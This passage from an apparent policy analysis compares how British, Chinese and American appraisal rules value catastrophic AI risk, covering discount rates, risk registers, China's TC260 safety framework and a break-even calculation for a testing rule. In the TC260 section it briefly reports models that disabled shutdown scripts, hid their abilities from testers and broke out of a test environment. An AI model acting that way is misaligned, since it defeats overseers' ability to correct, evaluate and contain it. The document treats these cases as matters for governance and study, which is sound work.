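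Before recommending an option, officials correct for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to promise too much, by raising the estimated costs and lowering the estimated benefits. This is sensible for railways, which often cost more than planned. For protection against a rare disaster, the usual error may run the other way, since people who have never seen the disaster may underestimate it. Officials also calculate switching values, the levels that uncertain assumptions would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. They then consider all these factors together to choose the preferred option.

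### A manual for smaller problems

The standard time horizon for a regulation is ten years, compared with 60 for a railway or a new building. An analyst assessing a frontier AI rule in 2026 would therefore count its effects until about 2036. The assessment would include a catastrophe expected by 2030 but not one expected in the 2040s. It would also leave out most of the damage from an early and permanent loss of control, and most of the benefits of any discovery that the rule delayed.

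Officials can agree a longer period with the Treasury when the effects last beyond 60 years. The Treasury's examples are vaccination programmes, nuclear waste storage, research and development, and measures against climate change. A research programme on AI safety fits that list easily. A rule for AI developers could qualify too, but its sponsors would have to argue for an exception to the ten-year standard.

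Appraisals normally count only effects on UK residents, who make up less than 1% of the world's population. If an engineered pandemic killed 1% of people everywhere, about 80 million would die, and a standard British appraisal would count roughly 700,000 of them. Even so, the restriction would seldom rule out a measure that protected Britain itself. It matters more for work that mainly benefits other countries, such as developing tests that foreign regulators can use. Putting residents first may be reasonable when a government builds a hospital, but if every government does so for a global danger, each weighs the full cost of its own measures against a small share of the benefit, and together they do too little.

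The Treasury also tells officials not to count changes in gross domestic product (GDP) when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect the whole economy and nobody can credibly estimate how the effect would differ between options. An appraisal of an AI rule therefore cannot include an averted economic collapse among the benefits or a lost national boom among the costs. Supporters and opponents of the rule may still make these claims in the rationale, where ministers decide whether the subject deserves attention.

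These limits make sense if a proposal is small compared with the country it affects. The Green Book does have a passage on "transformational change", which covers tipping points and self-reinforcing effects. The Treasury wrote it with large public investments in mind, but the description also fits AI systems that build better AI systems. Officials who rely on such effects must state their assumptions openly and support them with evidence, and for AI the evidence is the harder requirement to meet.

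### The percentage point for catastrophe

Until October 2026 the Treasury used a standard discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a proposal. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the formula:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Here δ is pure time preference, society's impatience to have benefits now. The last part reflects growing wealth, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who is already richer. The Treasury expected consumption per person to grow by 2% a year (g). With μ set at 1, a 2% rise in consumption makes an extra pound worth about 2% less. L is an allowance for "catastrophic risk".

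If a disaster could wipe out a project's benefits in any given year, the expected benefits shrink with each later year. In the lake town, the council might discount a new footbridge's benefits partly because a flood could destroy it before it had repaid its cost. The same reasoning would be a mistake for a flood wall, which is meant to make that disaster less likely. Yet L stays at 1% whatever the proposal does. Officials could count the reduced danger among the wall's benefits, but they would then discount those benefits at a rate that already allows for catastrophe.

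The formula therefore includes catastrophe as a fixed reason to give the future less weight. L reduces the present value of avoiding a £1 billion loss in 30 years by a quarter, from £477 million to £356 million. For effects on life and health, the Treasury left out the wealth term and used a discount rate of 1.5%, two-thirds of which was L.

The 1% covers more than the risk of human extinction. The Treasury includes natural disasters unconnected with the project, and a small premium because most projects bring larger benefits when the country is richer. It adds that the probability of catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries, which could not be true of human extinction. The 1% is still easy to mistake for an estimate of extinction risk, because the guidance calls it a "probability". As a yearly chance of extinction, it would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving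 the next century. The Stern Review, the Treasury's 2006 study of climate economics, used 0.1% a year, which gives about 90%.

#### What the reviewers changed

The Treasury asked two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to re-examine the rate. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) found that L combined existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk of obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". They recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. A railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom, when people least need the extra benefit, so its expected benefits should be discounted at a somewhat higher rate.

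They moved disasters into a separate term that is subtracted instead of added. For benefits without systematic risk, their formula gives 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5%, or 1.875%, where the final 0.5% reflects rare disasters such as very deep recessions. They settled on 2% after comparing the result with government bond yields, a survey and guidance in other countries. Adding the 1% premium gives 3%.

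The sign changes because the two approaches model different disasters. The risk of a disaster that destroys a project, or everyone who would have used it, lowers the project's expected benefits. If people survive but are much poorer, each pound saved for them is worth more than in normal times. An AI catastrophe could take either form. Vaccines stockpiled before an engineered pandemic would be very valuable to survivors but worthless if humanity went extinct. Freeman and Groom's approach therefore suits a catastrophe short of extinction better than extinction.

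They also proposed a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which bring their highest returns when society is in severe trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures against the largest attacks. A programme to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon seems to belong in this class, but its sponsors would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate. On Freeman and Groom's schedule, avoiding a £1 billion loss in 50 years would be worth £524 million today at the social insurance rate and £251 million at the standard one, compared with £197 million at the old rates. As with the American rates, the choice matters much less for a loss in five years, for which the figures are £928 million, £863 million and £842 million.

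Freeman and Groom advise officials against using any standard discount rate for the largest and most complex projects. They recommend analysing directly how such a project would change people's welfare, since it might alter economic growth itself. For irreversible outcomes such as extinction and lock-in, they prefer real options methods, although they are discussing the environment in that passage. Both recommendations would suit an appraisal of catastrophic AI risk better than the percentage point in the old formula. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, a blog post from the actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, describes evidence that the actuaries gave the reviewers on similar questions, including resilience and the effects on future generations.

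The Treasury announced a lower rate on 4 September, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and presented it as a way to increase investment. Chancellor John Healey confirmed the cut to 3% in the Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years. The new figure alone does not show what the 1% means, because the old formula, with L still standing for catastrophe, also gives 3% if the Treasury only lowers its growth forecast to 1.5%.

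### Disasters on the risk register

British officials also assess catastrophic risks without starting from value for money. The Cabinet Office assesses threats to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The January 2025 edition describes nearly 90 risks, from severe storms to nuclear attack. For each one, specialists write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", then rate its likelihood and its impact on separate five-band scales.

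The register's lowest likelihood band is below 0.2% and its highest is above 25%. These probabilities cover the next five years for an accident or natural hazard, and the next two for a deliberate attack. Past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks, so officials consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They will assign a rough probability even to an event with no precedent in Britain, which makes the register a better model than the discount formula for judging AI misuse.

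It is a poor model for extinction because the scenario leaves out highly unlikely variations and the impact scale tops out too low. The top band, "catastrophic", covers anything above 1,000 deaths, so a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands of people would get the same score as one that killed everyone.

The 2023 edition included AI among its "chronic" risks, long-term problems that wear down the economy, society or national security. Its examples of harm from AI were increased disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. Unlike acute risks, chronic risks do not receive scores for likelihood and impact. The government published a separate analysis of them in July 2025. A sudden catastrophe caused by AI does not clearly belong to either group, but the acute entries cover many of the possible results, such as a pandemic or the failure of the electricity grid, whether or not AI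 was involved.

That may be enough for planning an emergency response. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, councils, police forces and health bodies must assess the risk of emergencies and prepare for them. A hospital needs much the same beds and protective equipment whether a virus came from a market or from someone helped by an AI model. But planners mostly prepare for the consequences of a disaster, and a local council can do very little about a loss of human control. An entry in the register also does not require a developer to change anything.

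UK law does contain a precautionary principle, in the Environment Act 2021. The Act requires ministers to have due regard to a statement of five environmental principles, including precaution, when they make policy. Officials proposing new rules for AI would therefore have to take precaution into account when considering the effects of data centres on rivers and wildlife, but the duty does not cover the possibility that people lose control of the AI itself.

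### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, under five general principles and without a new law. A month later it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In a speech that October, Sunak took the warning of extinction seriously but told people not to lose sleep over it. He saw no need to rush into regulation and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

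He then hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and several leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. The institute had no legal power to require this, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had still not given it access to models before release.

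During the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July, which set out the new government's legislative programme, repeated the intention but named no bill. Keir Starmer's government then repeatedly postponed the legislation. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers would wait at least another year and prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright, a subject of dispute between AI companies and musicians and publishers. They had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025.

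In February 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This resembles Washington's turn from safety to security, but Britain kept more of the original safety concerns. The institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

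The government that succeeded Starmer's in 2026 inherited the institute, which still depends on developers' cooperation. Its chancellor, Healey, changed the discount rate in a way that makes long-term protection somewhat easier to justify, which could help a government that wanted to spend more on AI safety. The change places no duty on developers. To impose one, ministers need a bill, time in Parliament and an impact assessment that explains why the rules would work.

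### Why the money came first

The reasons are partly practical. A prime minister can set up a research team inside a department within months, using money that Parliament has already approved, but a law takes longer and gives its opponents many chances to change or delay it. The Green Book also makes research easier to justify than a rule. Officials can defend research as a way to reduce uncertainty, which the Treasury encourages, and can argue for a longer time horizon. Those who propose a rule have to explain how it will reduce harm, and in 2023 hardly anyone had evidence on that.

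Sunak's argument for waiting was also reasonable at the time. If ministers had legislated in 2023, they might have written tests into law that researchers soon abandoned. They could spend a modest sum on research and still legislate later, much as the lake town's council could measure the ice before ordering a cooling tower.

This account does not explain the delay after 2024. The Green Book did not stop Labour from keeping its promise, since ministers set the objectives and officials may leave the main benefit without a monetary value. Political and commercial reasons explain the delay better. Starmer had made economic growth his central aim and wanted American technology companies to invest in Britain, while the Trump administration was openly hostile to foreign regulation of those companies. The UK also has a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked British rules could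 release its model elsewhere first and lose less business than if it stayed out of the whole European market.

The case for doing more research before making any rule weakens as the research succeeds. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and laboratory tests may never settle some of the remaining questions, such as whether people could permanently lose control of AI. The institute's work also depends on access that companies can withdraw. A short law requiring developers to provide this access would add little to what they have already agreed to, and ministers would not have to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

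## China: development and security decided by the state

Chinese officials do not depend on a developer's goodwill in this way. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator. The assessment mostly covers the text a chatbot produces, above all political content. But the party leadership has also said that AI must stay under human control, and it could use the same procedure to address the risk of losing that control without having to win over an opposition or defend the rule in an independent court.

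### The case for deciding both together

The Chinese argument starts from the idea that falling behind is itself a danger. In April 2014 Xi Jinping told the first meeting of his national security commission that development is the foundation of security and security the condition for development. On this view, holding AI back to avoid an accident could leave the country poorer, dependent on foreign technology and less able to defend its networks, while ignoring safety could lead to a disaster that wipes out all the gains. The same authority should weigh both dangers, because a ministry responsible only for growth, or only for safety, will neglect the other.

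In *人工智能的四个“时代之问”中国如何作答* (2026), an article in the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, a law scholar at Tongji University describes Europe as putting safety first and America as leaving much to the market, while China sets a firm minimum for safety and no upper limit on innovation. The scholar says Chinese lawmakers pursue this through "small, fast and flexible" rules, each aimed at a problem that has already become visible, and local governments try out new uses of AI before the rest of the country adopts them.

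China's speed in regulating AI supports the argument. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and final rules in July. In between, it consulted the public and softened some of the strictest demands, such as a duty to guarantee accurate training data. The EU took more than five years to get from its first proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models.

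Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that officials should adjust safeguards to the specific risks they find as the technology develops, rather than look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research academy linked to the industry ministry, makes a similar point about companies, saying they can develop well only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel".

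In the lake town, a council that followed this advice would let the factory release a little warm water at one end of the lake, post a warden there, and stop the flow if the ice began to thin. It would learn more than if it banned the factory, and risk less than if it ignored the ice. But this works only if the first crack is small. If the ice gave way all at once, the council could not correct its mistake, and a loss of control over AI might happen the same way.

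### What the official phrases commit officials to

The phrase "coordinating development and security" goes back to Xi's 2014 argument, and the party's Central Committee included it in its guidance for the 2021–25 five-year plan. The phrase directs officials to pursue both aims but doesn't specify how much of one they may give up for the other. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest guidance from the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, gives development and security equal weight and, in the same sentence, makes innovation the first priority. Officials can therefore quote different parts of that sentence to justify either approving a model or stopping it.

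"Bottom-line thinking" means preparing for the worst case while working for the best. Xi made it the theme of a speech to senior officials in January 2019, when he warned of both unforeseen shocks and obvious dangers that people ignore. The phrase covers threats to party rule and financial stability as well as accidents. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025), by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, applies it to AI by asking what the field's "Chernobyl accident" would be. Its proposals include safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems that still work when something fails.

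Bottom-line thinking starts from the worst case, which is almost the reverse of Circular A-4. A Chinese official can therefore put loss of control on the agenda without estimating its probability. The weakness is that the leadership decides which bottom lines matter, and the phrase does not specify how much growth a country should give up to protect one.

"Inclusive and prudent" supervision has a more commercial origin. Premier Li Keqiang used the words in his 2017 report to the legislature, when ride-hailing and shared bicycles were spreading faster than the rules for them. In its 2019 regulations on the business environment, the State Council (China's cabinet) told officials to leave new technologies enough room to grow while ensuring quality and safety. Officials may neither simply ban a new technology nor leave it unsupervised. The 2023 rules for generative AI also use the phrase "inclusive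 and prudent". In practice this approach favours letting a product go ahead, but officials can intervene without first proving that it is harmful.

### From a speech to a model filing

Much Chinese policy on AI begins with a signal from the top leadership. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He later asked a conference in Shanghai how people can get along with thinking machines, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily.

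Two months later TC260 opened its new framework by promising to look for the right answers to Xi's questions. The preface repeats his description of the technology almost word for word, and the framework's principles include the monitoring and early warning he had asked for. This shows how quickly a standard-setter can adopt a leader's words as its agenda, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from, since Xi's speechwriters may have taken them from the same experts.

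Ministries then write the binding measures. The CAC issued the 2023 rules for generative AI jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for science, industry and public security. The rules require providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

Technical standards specify what the company must test. A TC260 document of February 2024 lists 31 risks, grouped under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It uses a separate set of questions to check that the model refuses when it should. The company submits its results to the provincial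 office of the CAC, which can run its own tests before passing the file to Beijing. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services.

A 90% pass mark is reasonable for checking a chatbot for offensive or politically unwelcome answers, but it is poorly suited to weapons knowledge, because one complete answer could be enough for an attacker. The 2024 document advises providers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but this advice is separate from the list of 31 risks that companies have to test for.

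The filing rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The European rules have much the same gap.

Shenzhen's AI regulation of 2022 allows companies to pilot low-risk products for which no national or local standard exists yet. TC260 also recommends sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company test a product under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. These pilots produce evidence about products such as driverless cars or medical software, where officials can limit the number of users and watch what goes wrong, but much less about dangers that officials would never knowingly allow to occur.

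### The 2019 rules on major decisions

The nearest Chinese equivalent to EU, US and UK impact assessments is in the State Council's Interim Regulations on Procedures for Major Administrative Decisions, which took effect in September 2019. Officials preparing a decision must analyse its costs, such as money, staff, resources and environmental damage, and its economic, social and environmental benefits, but only "as needed". The regulations set no discount rate, value of a statistical life or required ratio of benefits to costs.

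The duty to assess risk is firmer. If carrying out a decision could harm social stability or public safety, officials must assess whether the risk is controllable. Their assessment may be quantitative or qualitative. They must consult the departments concerned, identify where trouble could arise, and prepare preventive measures and a contingency plan. The government may go ahead if it finds the risk controllable. Otherwise, it must change the proposal until the risk is controllable.

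The risk in question is the one the decision itself creates. A city that plans a waste incinerator has to ask whether the plant might cause pollution or protests. Officials considering a rule that would slow down AI developers would have to look for trouble the rule might cause. They would consider the catastrophe it might prevent, if at all, among the rule's benefits, which they analyse as needed.

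The regulations cover only a small part of AI policy. They bind local governments from the county level upwards, and individual departments use them as a reference. They exclude emergency decisions, macroeconomic policy and, most importantly here, the making of government legislation. A city's plan for a large public computing centre could fall under them. The CAC's national measures follow a different procedure, which requires research and normally at least 30 days of public consultation.

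In 2004, the State Council told departments to explore cost-benefit analysis for legislation, especially on economic matters, but the CAC published no such analysis with its 2023 measures. Chinese officials, like European ones, can therefore regulate a harm that nobody has quantified, but companies in China have no proportionality test that they could realistically enforce in court.

### Weapons and loss of control in the safety framework

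The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese official document that deals most directly with catastrophe. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It told developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training sets and to trace who ultimately uses their systems.

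Version 2.0, from September 2025, says that the broad data used to train models may contain basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some systems can also look up further information. Extremists or terrorists could combine the two and weaken existing arms controls (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models acquire knowledge with military uses during training. The main remedy it quotes, excluding sensitive data from training, was already in version 1.0.

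TC260 changed its approach to loss of control more, though its description of the danger stayed almost the same. Both versions describe the possibility of an AI system that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control. In 2024 TC260 put this last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the social order. Its remedies for these risks dealt with biased data and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, and none was designed for a system that resists its operators. In 2025 the committee made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It asked that people keep control at critical stages of a system's operation and make the final decision, and it called for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

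TC260 now recognises that a switch does not help if the system has learned to avoid it. The 2026 framework describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It names no company, but the last example matches the Hugging Face breach. The preface warns that AI may have begun to speed up its own improvement, and that humans could lose the ability to predict and control its pace and direction. TC260 also wants research into common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. In 2024 it promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the 2026 text adds threats to human survival and development.

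Researchers would still struggle to turn this concern into a test. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in the Chinese literature. In ordinary use, the term can mean that a machine malfunctions or that people can no longer direct it. A regulator could measure malfunctions with existing methods for industrial equipment, but those methods would miss a capable system that works perfectly towards the wrong goal.

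#### Legal force

The framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. But Wen, the law professor, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. A firm that also needs to register its chatbot therefore has a good reason to comply. Wen added in an interview for *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), by state television's news service 央视新闻, that companies could gain their customers' trust by following the framework.

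Developers are supposed to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in version 2.0 of the framework, including rolling back to an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools, and keeping records of what a system has done. An official researcher quoted in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledges in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

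Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, officials grade a system by where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. They don't need to estimate the probability of a disaster, so the scheme is practical even when that probability is highly uncertain. But two officials could grade the same model differently, with no way to show which of them was wrong.

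Guidance can quickly become standards and rules in China. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary technical standards four months after version 1.0, and invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grading ten days after version 2.0. Rules on labelling AI-generated content have already taken effect. The proposal in version 1.0 that would matter most for frontier models, to register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, has progressed more slowly. The registration duty in force still depends on a service's influence over public opinion.

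### Binding law and emergency plans

China has no general AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. The main change since then came from amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes them as part of a trend towards more proactive governance of AI and cybersecurity. A new article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building computing infrastructure, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives developers no threshold or test for catastrophic risk.

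The amendments also raise the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. A large developer could pay that easily, but the regulator can also apply pressure in other ways, such as suspending a service. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* notes that the CAC often summons a company for an interview before imposing a formal penalty, giving it a chance to correct the problem. These interviews are an example of the "correct quickly" part of the Chinese argument. They also allow a company to change a dangerous practice without the public learning what the danger was.

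Under reporting rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, these deadlines could apply even if nobody understood why the agent had done it. Chinese officials might learn of an escape sooner than the European regulator did in July 2026, if somebody noticed the break-in and recognised it as serious.

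The national emergency plan that China's leaders revised in February 2025 also mentions AI security among the emergencies for which departments should prepare. Like Britain's risk register, the plan does not require developers to prevent an emergency, but it gives officials a reason to decide beforehand who would disconnect a system and who would have to be told.

### How scientists reach the leadership

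*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the Chinese discussion of catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In China, professors often bring technical knowledge and foreign ideas to officials, and some advise senior leaders directly. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the country's only Turing Award winner. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Officials listen to all three in a way that few outside campaigners could expect.

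Foreign scientists supported the group, and the Chinese government has heard much the same warning as Western governments, partly from the same people. Chinese researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and attended the Bletchley summit. Yao also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet to agree on common advice. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yao and Yoshua Bengio proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, independently carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their creators.

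In February 2025 the group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris summit and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. It is a network of existing bodies, with an address at Tsinghua, and it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association would test models itself. Some of its members test models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests cover dangerous chemistry, though the quality of the work is not always clear.

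Analysts disagree about how much these experts influence policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that one of Xi's speeches may reflect the experts' thinking, and call the association's creation a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophe. Geopolitechs, however, says academic debates seem to have limited influence on policymaking. It expects a newer international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to replace CnAISDA as China's main voice abroad. The organization opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members.

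Experts can influence policy more directly by helping to draft the safety framework. The contributors to version 2.0 included universities, research laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer. An engineer in the drafting group can get a warning about self-copying models into an official text without first persuading the Politburo. But the group also includes the companies whose products the text will cover, and outsiders cannot see what those companies asked the others to remove.

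### The talks with Washington in 2026

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for machines smarter than people. The Chinese text uses the ordinary term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November for the next round.

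Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

An incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because a call would give the receiving government some reason to think the attack was not deliberate. The sentence announcing the channel does not define an incident, so it is unclear whether either side would have to report an escaped agent that had not yet crossed a border. The comparison with a nuclear hotline also has limits. 苏 and 贾 (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that reasoning from nuclear weapons hides real differences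 between the technologies and treats a world of many actors as if it had only two. A private company or a user of an open-weight model could cause an AI incident without either government knowing.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The understanding is narrower than the dialogue and the incident channel, which cover AI risks in general, but it is more definite, because neither of those limits what either country may delegate to AI.

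### Political control, diplomacy or concern

Critics have good reasons to doubt that Chinese officials mean preventing catastrophe when they talk about AI safety. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and the filing procedure supports this conclusion. TC260's framework also includes a foreign-policy complaint under supply-chain risks. It accuses "certain countries" of using export restrictions to block other countries' development, a clear reference to American controls on advanced chips. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

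Diplomacy explains CnAISDA better than it explains the framework. TC260 releases each version of the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, and the main result has been work on Chinese technical standards. A week after the 2025 release, the government took a different initiative to the United Nations, about spreading the use of AI. Chinese companies have also helped draft a follow-up standard on risk grading, which would be unnecessary if the framework were written only to impress foreigners.

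A party that wants to control information also has reason to worry about a machine that nobody controls, and Sheehan and Singer make this connection when they list the party's fears. A circuit breaker would protect people from a runaway system, but it would also let officials shut down a service for political reasons. So if a safety measure strengthens the state, that is weak evidence that the concern behind it is false.

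Concern about catastrophic risk seems real among Chinese scientists and is increasingly visible among the people who write standards. It is much less certain what the top leadership would give up to reduce that risk. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice. The 2026 framework put more emphasis on catastrophic risk, but no public Chinese rule yet requires developers to show, before training or releasing a frontier model, that the model will not help build a biological weapon or escape its operators' control.

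Outsiders can read speeches, standards, final rules and sometimes drafts, but they can't see what advisers told the Politburo, how ministries argued over a measure, or how leaders ranked the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. Officials may have secretly assessed the probability and costs of an AI catastrophe, or they may never have written such an assessment. The CAC announces which services it has registered but not how they performed in its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever held back a model because of the information it could provide about weapons.

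## One proposed AI rule put through the four procedures

None of the four governments appears to have published a calculation comparing the cost of a frontier AI rule with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Many people believe such a calculation would always go against the rule, because officials can put a figure on its costs but not on its main benefit.

To check this, suppose each government considers a rule requiring developers to test every frontier model before release to see whether it helps with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, or attempts to escape control. A model that fails stays off the market until its developer fixes the fault. Both the rule and the costs used here are invented.

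### The American break-even

Let the rule cost $1 billion a year in the United States. It is worth that much if the expected deaths it prevents, valued in money, come to at least $1 billion a year. At the break-even point the two are equal, so p × N × V = C, or:

p = C / (N × V)

C is the yearly cost, N is the number of Americans the catastrophe would kill, and V is the value of a statistical life. The result, p, is the amount by which the rule must cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe, not the probability itself. For example, a rule that lowers the yearly probability from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 cuts it by 1 in 1,000.

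The $13 million figure for V is slightly out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department adjusts for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

| Americans killed | Break-even cut with V at $13 million | Break-even cut with V at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
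| 10,000 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 142 |
| 1 million | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 14,200 |
| 340 million (everyone) | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 4.8 million |

Updating V changes the answer by 9%, while the assumed death toll changes it by a factor of 34,000.

The rule costs $2.94 per American per year. In the last row, the analyst asks whether a typical person would pay that much to reduce their chance of dying that year by 1 in 4.8 million. Agencies make the same kind of comparison for car safety. The row seems to price the population at $4.8 quadrillion, more than 150 times what the country produces in a year, but the analyst does not need anyone to pay that sum.

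The larger the initial risk, the smaller the share of it the tests must remove for the rule to pass. If a catastrophe that kills a million Americans has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the tests must remove about 7% of the risk. At 1 in 10,000 they must remove about 70%, and at 1 in 20,000 the rule fails even if the tests are perfect. For a disaster that kills 10,000 people, a rule at this price can pass only if the yearly probability is above 1 in 142. Cost-benefit analysis therefore most favours the most extreme claims, contrary to the common belief.

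This is also a good reason to distrust it. Nobody can distinguish a rule that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 4.8 million from one that does nothing. An opponent could claim with equal confidence that testing would drive development to a less careful country and raise the risk by the same amount.

The American judge Richard Posner ran into a similar problem when he assessed a particle collider that some people feared could destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, a number he admitted he had "plucked" out of the air. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, using a price of $50,000 per life, and found a net loss of $100 million. The Department of Transportation's figure for a life is 284 times as high. *The Black Hole Case* rightly criticises the analysis as fragile, given such uncertain inputs.

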